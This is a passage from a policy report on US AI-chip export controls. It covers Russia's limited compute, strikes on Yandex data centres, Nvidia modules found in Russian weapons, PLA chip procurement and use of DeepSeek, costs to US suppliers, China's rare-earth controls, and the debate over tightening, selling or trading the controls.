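A chip shortage is the most likely explanation, since Huawei cannot meet demand even in China. The Chinese government has little reason to send chips to Sber while its own leading developers are waiting for them.

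Fear of American penalties probably matters less here than in other trade with Russia, because Huawei is already under heavy restrictions and a regional bank with little dollar business could handle the payment.

Russian developers would have difficulty using Huawei's Ascend chips even if the chips arrived, because their software runs on Nvidia's CUDA. Even DeepSeek failed to train a model on Ascend chips. Sber could more easily use Huawei's chips to run GigaChat for its users and keep its Nvidia chips for training, as Chinese companies do. But it would need a steady supply of Huawei's chips, which its chief executive, Herman Gref, did not get.

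### The route through Kazakhstan

Renting chips abroad has worked well for Chinese developers, and Kazakhstan is the most obvious place for Russians to try it. It has a long border and close business ties with Russia, and it can buy American chips with a licence. *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, notes that both of the country's national supercomputers use Nvidia H200s.

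Freedom Holding, a Kazakh financial group, said during a visit by Huang in October 2026 that it was ordering up to 300 servers with B300 chips. With eight chips per server, the full order would have the computing power of about 6,000 H100s, nearly four times that of Russia's five known machines. Kazakhstan's government also plans a $10 billion site with 100,000 GPUs at Ekibastuz, a coal-mining town.

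On 26 November, Kazakhstan's President Tokayev told Putin in Moscow that Sber and Yandex were welcome in his country's market. AsiaOne also reports that a new Russian decree lets companies use data centres abroad if the security services agree. Neither Sber nor Yandex has said whether it will move anything abroad.

American law makes it difficult to rent chips on a large scale. The November rule on remote access covers Russian customers as well as Chinese ones, so a Kazakh data centre would need a licence to rent them more than a few hundred modern chips. Sber has also been under full US Treasury sanctions since April 2022, so a company that serves it could face secondary sanctions.

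Kazakhstan also has a lot to lose. RUSI reports that Kazakhstan's first national supercomputer was late because of the wait for an American export licence, and the Ekibastuz plan depends on many more licences. Freedom's founder, Timur Turlov, gave up his Russian citizenship in 2022 and cut his business links with Russia. A few hundred chips rented through an intermediary might escape notice, but a cluster large enough to train a leading Russian model would be much harder to hide, and hosting one would put at risk the chip supply that Kazakhstan needs for its own plans.

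### The strikes of October 2026

Ukrainian drones hit three of Yandex's six data centres within four nights. They struck Sasovo, which housed the supercomputers Chervonenkis and Lyapunov, on the night of 7–8 October. They hit Kaluga the next night and Vladimir, which housed the supercomputer Galushkin, on the night of 10–11 October. Kyiv called the strikes a response to Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centres, according to Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026).

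Whether the supercomputers survived is disputed. Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026), an article from the science news site T-invariant, quotes four specialists who were convinced that the company's computing capacity had been seriously damaged. Yandex cools its servers with outside air, so fans could have drawn soot into areas the fire did not reach. Soot conducts electricity and can short-circuit a board.

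Yandex gave a different account eleven days later, telling the state newspaper Российская газета that all three machines were undamaged and that it was setting them up at separate new sites (*"Яндекс" разместил три своих суперкомпьютера на новых площадках*, 2026). The specialists were reasoning from the design of the buildings. Yandex could inspect the machines, but it had good reason to reassure its customers. On either account, Yandex lost the use of its best training hardware for at least some weeks.

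The Moscow Times reports that the Yandex and Sber facilities hit in October accounted for about 11% of Russia's data-centre capacity, and that full repairs could take up to six months. Yandex permanently lost about 3% of the affected cloud customers' data.

Sanctions make such an attack more harmful. An American company that lost 1,000 GPUs to a fire could order new ones, but replacing damaged Nvidia chips could take Yandex years, according to T-invariant's article. Moving the machines to separate sites protects them from a single strike but makes it harder to use all three for one large training run.

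### How much of the lag is due to sanctions?

Russia's AI industry has several other problems, and some are older than the war.

| Cause | Before 2022 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence on foreign chips | Already nearly total for AI training | Sanctions turned it into a shortage |
| Emigration of specialists | A long-standing problem | About 100,000 IT workers left in 2022, by the digital ministry's estimate |
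| Cost of capital | Central bank rate of 8.5% at the start of 2022 | 21% from October 2024 to June 2025 |
| Electricity | Not a serious limit, since the five supercomputers needed only about 5 megawatts | Putin called power and grids "bottlenecks" in November 2026 |
| Worldwide shortage of memory and AI chips | A different chip shortage, from 2020 | Severe by 2026 |
| Strikes on data centres | None | October 2026 |

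The worldwide shortage is part of the reason Russian buyers now pay more. CNews' *Игрушка для богачей* (2026) reported in August that prices of many server components in Russia had risen several-fold in six months. American and European companies were also paying much more for memory at the time. Sanctions did not cause this global rise, but they add intermediaries' margins and the risk of seizure.

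High interest rates explain the troubles of small cloud companies better than they explain Sber's. Ten thousand H100s, bought as eight-chip servers at $400,000 each, would have cost about $500 million. Sber made a profit equivalent to about $17 billion in 2024, so it could have paid for them with two weeks' profit, but it could not order them from Nvidia.

In 2024, Yandex's former parent company sold the Russian business and kept a cloud company outside Russia, now called Nebius, with many former Yandex engineers. Nebius can buy Nvidia's chips, and in September 2025 it signed a contract worth at least $17.4 billion to supply Microsoft with compute. Some of the people who built Yandex's systems thus succeeded once they had chips, Western investors and Western customers. The war and the sanctions cut off the business that stayed in Russia from all three. Because Nebius had these advantages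 together, its success does not show how much the chips alone mattered.

Emigration is harder to attribute to sanctions. Many specialists left because they opposed the war or feared conscription, and would have left even if Nvidia had kept selling to Russia. Others followed foreign employers that closed their Russian offices, or wanted to use equipment they could no longer get in Russia.

Without sanctions, Sber and Yandex could probably have bought tens of thousands of modern chips by 2026, enough to train models like DeepSeek's. They would still have been well behind the leading American AI companies, which spend more on data centres in a year than Sber earns.

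## Do the controls hold back military AI?

The controls probably slow the military uses of AI that need a data centre, but they hardly affect those that need only one small computer. Russia puts cheap AI modules in drones and missiles despite a near-total ban on selling it electronics. China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), openly ask suppliers for restricted Nvidia chips, mostly in small numbers, and use models from civilian developers such as DeepSeek.

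### From one module to a data centre

| Military use | Hardware it needs | Do the American limits for China cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding a drone to its target | One module costing a few hundred dollars | No |
| Analysing images and signals, or adapting an existing model | One to a few eight-chip servers | Yes, but so few chips are easy to hide |
| Training large models, or running them for a whole army | Thousands of chips | Yes |

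A drone only has to run a model that somebody has already trained. The model compares the camera's images with patterns it has learned, so the drone can keep following a target after jamming cuts its link to the operator. Training such a model takes a few servers at most.

Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a computer smaller than a bank card, is made for robots and smart cameras. The 16-gigabyte version performs up to 100 trillion 8-bit operations per second. This gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of at most 800, well below the export-control limit of 4,800 for chips not meant for data centres. A limit low enough to cover the Jetson would also cover ordinary gaming cards, so only restrictions on particular buyers can keep it from a Chinese arms maker.

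### What Ukraine finds in Russian weapons

Ukraine's military intelligence agency takes captured Russian weapons apart and lists their foreign components in an online database. *Ukraine's Defence Intelligence reveals contents of new Shahed drone with AI* (Khrystoforov, 2025) reports that a Shahed attack drone shot down in June 2025 had an infrared camera and an Nvidia Jetson Orin module. The database entry, *Shahed-136 (GERAN-2) MS001* (War & Sanctions, 2025), identifies the module as a developer kit, a version that Nvidia sells to students and hobbyists.

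Defence Intelligence of Ukraine found another Jetson Orin, on a Chinese-made circuit board, in the V2U, a drone that reportedly picks its own targets by image recognition (Defence Blog's *Ukraine finds NVIDIA, Sony parts in Russian AI-powered drone*). In August 2026, the agency reported finding a Jetson in a Russian cruise missile (*Nvidia Jetson microcomputer found in russia's new Monochrome missile*, 2026). It says only that the module "may indicate" the use of AI, since a Jetson can also do simpler video processing.

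Nvidia released the Jetson module that Ukraine says it found in a Russian S-71M missile a year after the company stopped selling to Russia, according to OODA Loop's *Ukraine Says Nvidia Jetson Gear Found in Russian S-71M Missile*. Nvidia replied that many resellers offer used Jetsons and that it cannot track them. Other new parts reach Russia quickly. A Japanese automotive motion sensor that went on sale at the end of 2024 was in a Russian drone by January 2026 (Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's Defence Intelligence reveals details of Russian drone carrying Verba anti-aircraft missiles* (2026)).

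*Nvidia AI Computers Keep Turning Up in Russian Drones and Missiles* (Jackson, 2026) counted nine Nvidia entries among the database's 6,377 component records that November. The database lists types of component, so this count does not show how many drones carry an Nvidia module. But even ten thousand modules, at $500 each, would cost only $5 million, about as much as a dozen eight-chip AI servers. Although the ban on sales to Russia covers these modules, customs officers would struggle to spot a trade that small.

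Russia also uses Chinese parts and simpler computers. Most of the parts that Ukraine identified in the jet-powered Geran-4 drone are Chinese, including the engine, according to Militarnyi's *Defence Intelligence of Ukraine Finds Extensive Western Components in Russian Geran-4 Drone*. The newer Geran-5 has a Chinese engine and modem, and a tracker built around a Raspberry Pi, a cheap British-designed hobby computer (DroneXL, 2026). Yet American companies made most of the Geran-5's Western components, according to The Kyiv Independent's *American, European microchips found in Russia's latest missile-like drone*. Russia has therefore replaced some Western suppliers but still uses Western chips.

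Euromaidan Press' *Geran drones* describes a $50 Raspberry Pi guiding a Geran-4 into a Ukrainian grain ship despite jamming. Russia may be using the Raspberry Pi because Nvidia's Jetson modules are scarce, or because a cheaper computer is good enough. If such attacks typically use computers like this one, even a complete cut-off of Nvidia modules would do little to stop them.

Wreckage shows which parts Russia obtained, but not how long a factory waited for them or how many more drones it would have built with a better supply. Ukrainian intelligence also has an interest in publicising Western parts, because it wants tighter sanctions.

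### Which chips does the PLA ask for?

The PLA publishes many of its requests to suppliers. WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) examined more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025. More than 540 of them name a particular AI chip. Nvidia's A100 appears in 177 records, the A800 in 70, the H100 in 58 and the H800 in 17. Some of the A100 records date from before the first controls in 2022, but requests for all these chips continued after BIS restricted them.

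WireScreen's data do not fully support the title of its announcement. The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* points out that the records do not show whether restricted chips reached the military. WireScreen also found failed tenders and supplier shortages, which suggest that the controls caused the PLA some difficulty.

Most of the known requests are small. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for 16 H100s, according to *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The laboratory wanted to model how objects appear to radar and infrared sensors, using a DeepSeek model with 70 billion weights. At one byte per weight, that model fits on a single H100. Exovera's *China's Procurement of Restricted NVIDIA AI Chips* reports that in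 January 2025 the logistics department of the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA, sought one eight-chip H100 server and specified "genuine licensed products".

The largest contract in WireScreen's study, worth about $55 million, was for a cluster of 474 servers for the National University of Defense Technology. That is about $116,000 per server, far less than the roughly $400,000 an eight-chip AI server costs, so these servers were probably much less powerful.

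Records of completed purchases are better evidence than requests. Baptista (2026) reviewed 26 procurement and corporate records from 2026 for the Reuters article *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*. The prices per chip below use that article's exchange rate.

| Buyer | Chips | Price per chip |
|---|---|---|
| Northwestern Polytechnical University | 2 H200s | about $61,500 |
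| Shenzhen University | 3 H100s | about $36,000 |
| Beihang University | 4 A800s | about $17,000 |
| Wuhan University of Technology | 4 A100s | about $12,000 |

Northwestern Polytechnical and Beihang belong to the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group of universities that work closely with the arms industry. Northwestern Polytechnical has been on the Entity List since 2001. Its management school bought the university's H200s, at about twice the usual price, so the purchase is weak evidence of weapons work.

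The university's cybersecurity school rented two servers with eight H200s each for seven months to adapt and train AI models, at about $62,000 per server. If the school had the servers full-time, it paid about $1.50 per chip-hour, which is cheap by international standards. Customs officers also can't stop rentals inside China, because nothing crosses the border, and the November 2026 rule on remote access does little to restrict the use of chips already there.

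### Civilian models in military systems

The PLA also benefits from American chips when it uses models that civilian companies trained on them. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, from October 2025, found dozens of procurement documents from the previous six months in which the PLA sought tools based on DeepSeek's models. A Reuters investigation that month found a dozen tenders that indicated the use of DeepSeek and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen (Taipei Times, 2025).

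McFaul and Bresnick describe requests for DeepSeek-based systems to command groups of unmanned vehicles, analyse flight paths and support "psychological attack". One unit wanted a training ground for cyber operations that would work with DeepSeek and offer "intelligent penetration" of networks. According to NDTV's *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms*, the US State Department says DeepSeek has "willingly provided" support to China's military. However, the PLA could use the company's models without its help, because anyone can download the weights.

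Some of the claims in Chinese military papers are doubtful. One paper that Jamestown cites says DeepSeek is small enough to run on drones. DeepSeek-V3 takes up 671 gigabytes at one byte per weight, while the Jetson in Russia's missile has 16 gigabytes of memory, so only a much smaller version would fit. Researchers at an army academy recommend V3 for small vehicles, saying it is more compact than R1, but the two models are the same size. They also warn that V3's target assignments are sometimes too aggressive.

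The PLA's AI-related requests do not show that it has working systems. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) covers more than 9,000 of these requests from 2023 and 2024. Many had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments. None was for a major weapons system, and the study could not determine which projects produced anything the PLA adopted.

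### Should controls cover civilian buyers too?

Supporters of broad controls argue that nobody can separate China's military AI from its civilian AI. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, examined 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. Of the 338 suppliers that won at least two contracts, nearly three-quarters were companies that reported no state ownership. Most of these companies were not under American sanctions, so a ban limited to known arms makers would miss them. But state-owned companies and defence research institutes made up 11 of the top 15 suppliers.

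The PLA's use of DeepSeek strengthens this argument. Even if no Nvidia chip reached a military buyer, the PLA could still download a model that a civilian company had trained on Nvidia chips. Probasco and colleagues conclude that looser controls would make it easier for the PLA to develop and use AI.

Critics reply that an army needs few chips and can take them first. Jensen Huang has said that China does not need American technology to build its military, and that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips for security reasons. PLA units keep asking for Nvidia chips in their tenders, which contradicts the second claim, although many requests also require Chinese technology. One supplier, 100 Trust, has won military and defence-industry contracts for AI hardware worth tens of millions of yuan, and builds its systems mainly on Huawei's processors and Ascend chips.

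The first claim fits the public numbers better. Suppose that each of the 322 WireScreen records naming an A100, A800, H100 or H800 was for ten eight-chip servers, which is more than most known requests. Those servers would together have the computing power of about 12,000 H100s, or less than 0.5% of what Chinese companies could use around the start of 2026. A government that gave its military priority would run out of chips for needs of that size only in an extreme shortage.

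But an army with priority for chips still can't get a better model than its country's developers can build. If the controls keep Chinese models several months behind American ones, the PLA's versions will be behind too. A six-month-old model can still translate intercepted messages or sort satellite images, but in cyber operations a better model may find a flaw that an older one misses. British and American government testers found Chinese models well behind at exploiting software flaws. Broad controls therefore probably limit China's cyber operations more than its drones.

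The number of chips could matter more if armies begin to run thousands of AI agents at once to search for software flaws or simulate battles. A few servers would then not be enough, and the PLA would compete with Alibaba and ByteDance for scarce chips. It would probably win, leaving fewer chips for civilian users and for the research that its next model depends on.

### What only governments know

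The argument that the PLA needs few chips depends on public tenders, which leave out its secret projects. A large military data centre would most likely be among those projects, so small public tenders cannot show that the PLA's total demand is small. CSET does not link to the requests it quotes, because they are sensitive and no longer online, so outsiders cannot easily check how it read them.

Governments publish some of their conclusions but little of the evidence. The Pentagon reported in December 2025 that the PLA relies on smuggling networks for restricted American AI chips while also working on domestic alternatives (FDD, 2025). It also said that China is still developing the capabilities it needs for "intelligentized warfare", China's term for warfare built around AI (California Insider, *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China's Military*). The US-China Economic and Security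 Review Commission, which advises Congress, called the gap in computing power "substantial, largely due to U.S. export controls" (Stan, 2026, *US commission says China's military is seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips*). That judgement is about China as a whole, so it doesn't show how much computing power the military has.

For Russia, the missing facts are how many drones carry AI modules and how often those drones hit targets that others would have missed. The two armies probably have estimates, but each has reasons to keep them secret. None of the studies of Chinese tenders or Russian wreckage identifies a weapon that either country cancelled or delayed for lack of AI chips. Such a case would be the clearest evidence that the controls work on the battlefield, but a military would try to hide it.

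## What do the controls cost, and do they speed up China's self-reliance?

American suppliers have lost sales, jobs and market value because of the controls, although the AI boom has more than made up for Nvidia's losses. China has responded with export controls of its own, and the United States has held back some restrictions to protect its supply of Chinese rare earths. The American controls have probably also sped up China's effort to make its own chips, but that effort began years earlier and still produces far too few.

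### Nvidia's losses

Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion on the H20 in spring 2025, about a tenth of its revenue that quarter. NVIDIA (2025) reported selling $4.6 billion worth of H20s in the same quarter, before the licence requirement, and expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the next quarter. The write-off was so large because few customers outside China wanted the H20, so part of the cost came from the sudden change of policy.

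The larger loss is the market itself, which Nvidia valued at $50 billion, according to Computer Weekly. In August 2025 the company warned that it might be "effectively foreclosed" from selling data-centre chips in China (Fortune, 2025). Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* cites an estimate that Nvidia had 66% of China's AI chip market in 2024. Jensen Huang said in 2026 that Nvidia's share had dropped to zero, but he said this before the H200 deliveries of the summer and autumn.

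Nvidia has grown quickly without China. Its revenue in the quarter to 25 October 2026 was $115.8 billion, double that of a year earlier (NVIDIA). If the Chinese market is worth $50 billion a year, winning all of it would have added about 11% to that quarter's revenue. Nvidia may not have had enough chips to do so, since it competes for scarce memory and factory capacity. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) reports that Nvidia's commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter. As long as Nvidia can sell everything it makes, most of the chips it cannot sell in China go to other buyers. Losing the Chinese market would hurt Nvidia more if demand elsewhere fell.

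### Why two studies of suppliers disagree

Most suppliers have no AI boom to make up for lost sales. Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) examined what happens to American companies when BIS puts one of their Chinese customers on a restricted list. *Securing Technological Leadership?*, their staff study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, compared each affected supplier with companies of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China.

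| Outcome for affected suppliers | Change |
|---|---|
| Share price in the 20 days after the listing, beyond market movements | −2.5% |
| Market value | −$857 million on average; −$130 billion for all 156 suppliers |
| Revenue | −8.6% |
| Employees | −6.6% |
| Spending on buildings and equipment | No significant change |

Banks also reduced fixed-term lending to these suppliers, charged them higher interest and set shorter repayment periods. The suppliers pulled back from China more than the law required. They ended 50% to 75% more relationships with Chinese customers that were not on any list, probably because they feared later listings or resale to a listed company. Over the next three years, they did not find enough new customers in the United States or friendly countries to replace the ones they lost.

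The yearly estimates may be somewhat too high. Crosignani and colleagues left out 17 suppliers whose share price had reacted more to a later listing than to the first, though they report that including these suppliers gives similar but less precise results. In a later study, Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli followed the same losses through to American mutual funds and found that the more exposed funds performed worse.

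CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* seems to contradict the New York study. It divides the 30 companies in a leading index of chip shares by whether their managers had told investors that the controls affected them, then compares their research spending in the two years before and after each set of controls. After the United States listed Huawei in 2019, spending rose by about 30% in both groups. After the October 2022 rules, it rose by 68% in the affected companies and 27% in the others.

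The two studies measure different things, in different companies and periods. A company can lose sales and lay off staff while protecting its research budget, and the New York study also found no significant cut in investment. That study includes many industries and mostly listings from before October 2022, while CSIS looked at large chip companies during the AI boom. The 2022 rules mainly affected companies selling AI chips, or the machines to make them, just as ChatGPT set off a rush to buy both. CSIS gives this as one explanation for its result, along with government subsidies and the companies' large market shares.

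The 68% figure therefore shows only that the boom outweighed any harm from the controls. Affected companies might have spent even more on research with Chinese revenue. The index also dates from September 2024, so it excludes companies that had shrunk too much by then. The 2019 comparison is fairer because no comparable boom favoured the affected group, and it shows no damage to research. Damage could still come later. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* warns that American companies are losing market share in China, and with it the revenue that pays for their next generation of technology.

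Ending all American chip sales to China would cost far more. *Decoupling Risks* (Long 2025), a study for the Washington think tank ITIF, estimates that American chip companies would lose about $77 billion of sales in the first year. South Korean, European, Taiwanese and Japanese companies would gain a combined $62 billion, and mainland Chinese companies only $9 billion. Long concludes that the United States should keep its controls to a minimum. But if four-fifths of the lost sales would go to allies, the same figures support getting the allies to adopt matching controls, as the MATCH Act would.

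### China's own controls

China refines most of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in strong magnets. It also refines nearly all the world's gallium, which is used in radar and power electronics, and is the leading producer of germanium, which is used in infrared lenses and optical fibre. Since 2023 it has restricted exports of all three.

| Date | China's measure |
|---|---|
| August 2023 | Requires licences to export gallium and germanium |
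| December 2024 | Bans exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, a day after BIS announces its controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) |
| April 2025 | Requires licences for seven rare earths, after new American tariffs |
| October 2025 | Announces controls on five more rare earths and on some foreign-made goods that contain Chinese ones |
| November 2025 | Suspends the October controls for a year, and the December 2024 ban until 27 November 2026 |
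| November 2026 | Extends the suspension of the October controls to 10 January 2027 |

China's April 2025 licensing rules for rare earths had the quickest effect. Carmakers ran short of magnets within weeks, and Ford closed a Chicago factory for a week in May. The October rules were aimed more directly at chips. Chinese officials would have decided case by case on applications to export rare earths for making logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, or for AI with military uses. BIS uses almost the same threshold for advanced logic factories.

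The Nexperia dispute showed that China can also cause trouble with very simple chips. Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by China's Wingtech, makes transistors and diodes that cost a few cents each. Wingtech had been on the Entity List since December 2024, so the American 50% rule of 29 September 2025 covered Nexperia too. The next day the Dutch government used a 1952 law to take control of the company's major decisions, citing serious management failures. Court papers later showed that American officials had told the Dutch in June that Nexperia would probably have to replace its Chinese chief executive to escape the restrictions.

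On 4 October China banned exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, which packaged about 70% of the company's products. Carmakers had few of the parts in stock, and Honda stopped production at a plant in Mexico. China began to allow exceptions in early November, and the Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November, but Nexperia's Dutch and Chinese operations continued to fight over supplies. The Dutch government had thus lost much of its leverage within two months, in a dispute over parts that export controls on advanced chips would not cover.

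The truce of November 2025 paused the American 50% rule and China's October rare earth controls for one year. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a two-month extension on 23 September 2026, after meeting the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng. According to ChinaTechNews' *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026), Bessent wanted "a bigger deal as opposed to just a series of smaller things". The two sides also discussed a formal dialogue on AI, with a channel for reporting serious incidents. On 9 November China confirmed that the extension covered the pause on its rare earth controls (AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026)).

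China's export controls have already limited American ones by leading Washington to pause the 50% rule and hold off blacklisting more than 100 Chinese companies. Any assessment of the drawbacks of export controls should include this loss of freedom to use them, which doesn't appear in suppliers' accounts.

### Did the controls give Huawei a protected market?

Critics of the controls argue that they brought Huawei the Chinese customers that subsidies could not. China spent heavily on its chip industry after 2014, but its companies still preferred foreign chips. The research firm IC Insights estimated that factories in China, including foreign-owned ones, supplied only about 16% of the chips the country used in 2020, hardly more than in 2014. Once Chinese companies could no longer count on Nvidia, they had to buy from Huawei, and their orders now fund the development of its next chips. CSIS's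 *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* concludes that the controls are "inadvertently catalyzing" a more urgent push for self-reliance.

Huawei's sales fit this account. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026, based on orders from Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and others. The price of its 950PR chip has reportedly risen by about 20%. Software may matter more in the long run. Huawei's engineers worked with DeepSeek before it released its V4 model in April 2026, and DeepSeek did not give Nvidia or AMD the same early access. Each popular model that runs well on Huawei's chips makes it easier for other Chinese developers to switch from Nvidia.

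Defenders of the controls reply that China had already decided to replace foreign chips. In 2014 its government published a plan for the chip industry and set up a national investment fund, and in 2015 its "Made in China 2025" programme made chips a priority. CSIS's *Collateral Damage* notes that the $47.5 billion fund of May 2024 was the third such round in a decade. A CSIS report described by Export Compliance Daily (2024) compares selling China chip equipment to selling it the best American nuclear submarines, which China would copy as fast as it could and give the technology to its own shipyards. By this reasoning, China would not have been content to depend on the United States even if it could buy chip equipment freely.

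China's drive for self-reliance began before the controls, but the controls may still have sped it up. A government can want its companies to buy local chips for years without persuading them to. The controls gave private companies such as Tencent their own reason to buy local chips, since any foreign supplier might be cut off.

Beijing has also protected Huawei by discouraging purchases of Nvidia's H20 in 2025 and keeping most of its H200s out of China in 2026, so Washington's restrictions explain less of Huawei's recent sales than of its earlier ones. More protection would not help Huawei much now, because it already sells every AI chip it can make. Its $12 billion in AI chip sales for 2026 equals about ten days of Nvidia's data-centre revenue at the October quarter's rate.

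The United States increases demand for Huawei's chips by keeping Nvidia's out of China, but it and its allies also withhold lithography machines and HBM, which limits how much of that demand Huawei can meet. The self-reliance argument is therefore a better objection to restricting chips alone than to restricting all three, at least until China can make its own machines and memory.

### What firm data show about cause and effect

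An older American rule offers a better test of whether controls cause innovation. In 2007 BIS restricted exports to China of certain goods that the Chinese military could use. It had planned to cover 77 customs categories but dropped 18 after a review. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese companies that had imported the restricted goods with companies that had imported only the goods BIS dropped.

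The restricted group's imports of these goods from the United States fell by 89.5% from their earlier average. Imports from all countries fell by 55.4%, so other foreign suppliers replaced only part of the loss. The companies' research spending rose by 49.1% and their patent applications by 41.3%. The effect was strongest among companies not owned by the state. Chinese suppliers of the restricted goods more than quadrupled their patent applications in related technologies.

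This is good evidence that controls can make the target's companies do more research, because it has a plausible comparison group. The comparison is imperfect because BIS chose which goods to drop after considering their military value, how much of them American companies exported and whether China could buy them elsewhere, all of which could affect how a buyer responds. Patent counts are also a poor measure of whether the new products were any good. China was subsidising patent applications at the time, though the subsidies would distort the result only if they favoured the restricted group.

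The result is less certain to hold for AI chips. A company that loses access to an American electronic component may be able to design a substitute within a few years, but only ASML has ever sold an EUV machine. Controls can increase research and still leave the target worse off if that research replaces only part of what it used to import. Liu and colleagues measured the increase in research, but not whether the companies ended up with better technology than they would have bought.

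The New York study also found that, after a listing, the targeted Chinese companies formed new relationships with Chinese suppliers, and their total number of suppliers did not change significantly. Their existing foreign suppliers also sold more, especially those in countries allied with the United States. Purchases from ASML are the best-known example.

China's own export controls can also push its customers toward self-reliance. Liu and colleagues cite a study that found China's 2010 cuts in rare earth exports encouraged new sources of supply and more innovation in the industries that used the metals. If export controls speed up self-reliance, China also loses some of its hold over foreign buyers each time it restricts exports.

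### Tighten, sell or trade?

McGuire wants to keep the controls and close the gaps in them. He argues that China equals or surpasses the United States in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity, which leaves computing power as the only major US advantage. He says the compute used to train leading models has grown by a factor of 4.2 a year since 2018, much faster than Chinese chip production, and he cites Huawei's small output as evidence that the controls work. His claim that an advantage in chips produces a lasting lead in AI is weaker, because Chinese models have stayed only months behind with a small fraction of the compute.

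Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants to sell chips to China. He told an interviewer in 2026 that American policy had "already largely backfired" because it gave up a market of that size. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made a narrower case in July 2025, saying the United States should sell China its fourth-best chip and get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. The best argument for this is that CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, is harder to replace than a chip because millions of developers already know it. Beijing's limits on imports hinder this plan, and Lutnick's open description of it probably encouraged them.

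A third policy is to trade the controls for concessions from China. Bessent said in July 2025 that the H20 restriction had been "a negotiating chip" in trade talks with China, and the United States treated the 50% rule the same way in the truce. The case for trading is that the controls lose value as China builds its own industry, so Washington should get something for them while Beijing still wants relief. A trade could also restore rare earth supplies faster than new mines can.

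The objection to bargaining with export controls is that China can impose a new restriction whenever it wants an American one lifted. Allies also have less reason to give up sales for a security rule that Washington may later trade away. Beijing dislikes the practice too, and Ma quotes Chinese experts urging Washington to stop using new restrictions "as bargaining leverage". Bessent does not always favour relaxing controls, since his department helped write the November 2026 rule on remote access.

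| Policy | Factual claim it depends on | Main aim |
|---|---|---|
| Tighten (McGuire) | China cannot soon replace American chips, and more chips would give it much better AI | The largest possible lead in AI |
| Sell weaker chips (Huang, Lutnick) | Sales would keep Chinese developers on American technology and slow Huawei | American market share and influence |
| Trade controls for concessions (Bessent) | Beijing would pay for relief and keep its promises | Stable trade and secure supplies |

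The claim that selling American chips to China slows Huawei has hardly been tested, because few H200s have reached mainland China. It would be supported if Huawei's orders fell, or Chinese developers returned to CUDA, after large deliveries of American chips. Beijing's promises about goods are easier to check than its promises about AI. Bessent said in September that China was meeting its pledge to buy 25 million tonnes of soybeans but falling short on other farm products. Neither government can as easily count the chips the other is using to train a model for its army.

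People would still disagree about aims even if they all accepted the same figures. Two officials could agree that tighter controls would keep Chinese models an extra six months behind and would also cut off American carmakers' supply of magnets for a season. An official who expects AI to decide the military balance would accept that trade-off, while one who thinks a trade war is the nearer danger would not. They could also disagree about whether slowing civilian AI in China, including its use in medicine and science, is a benefit, a regrettable side effect or a reason to restrict less.
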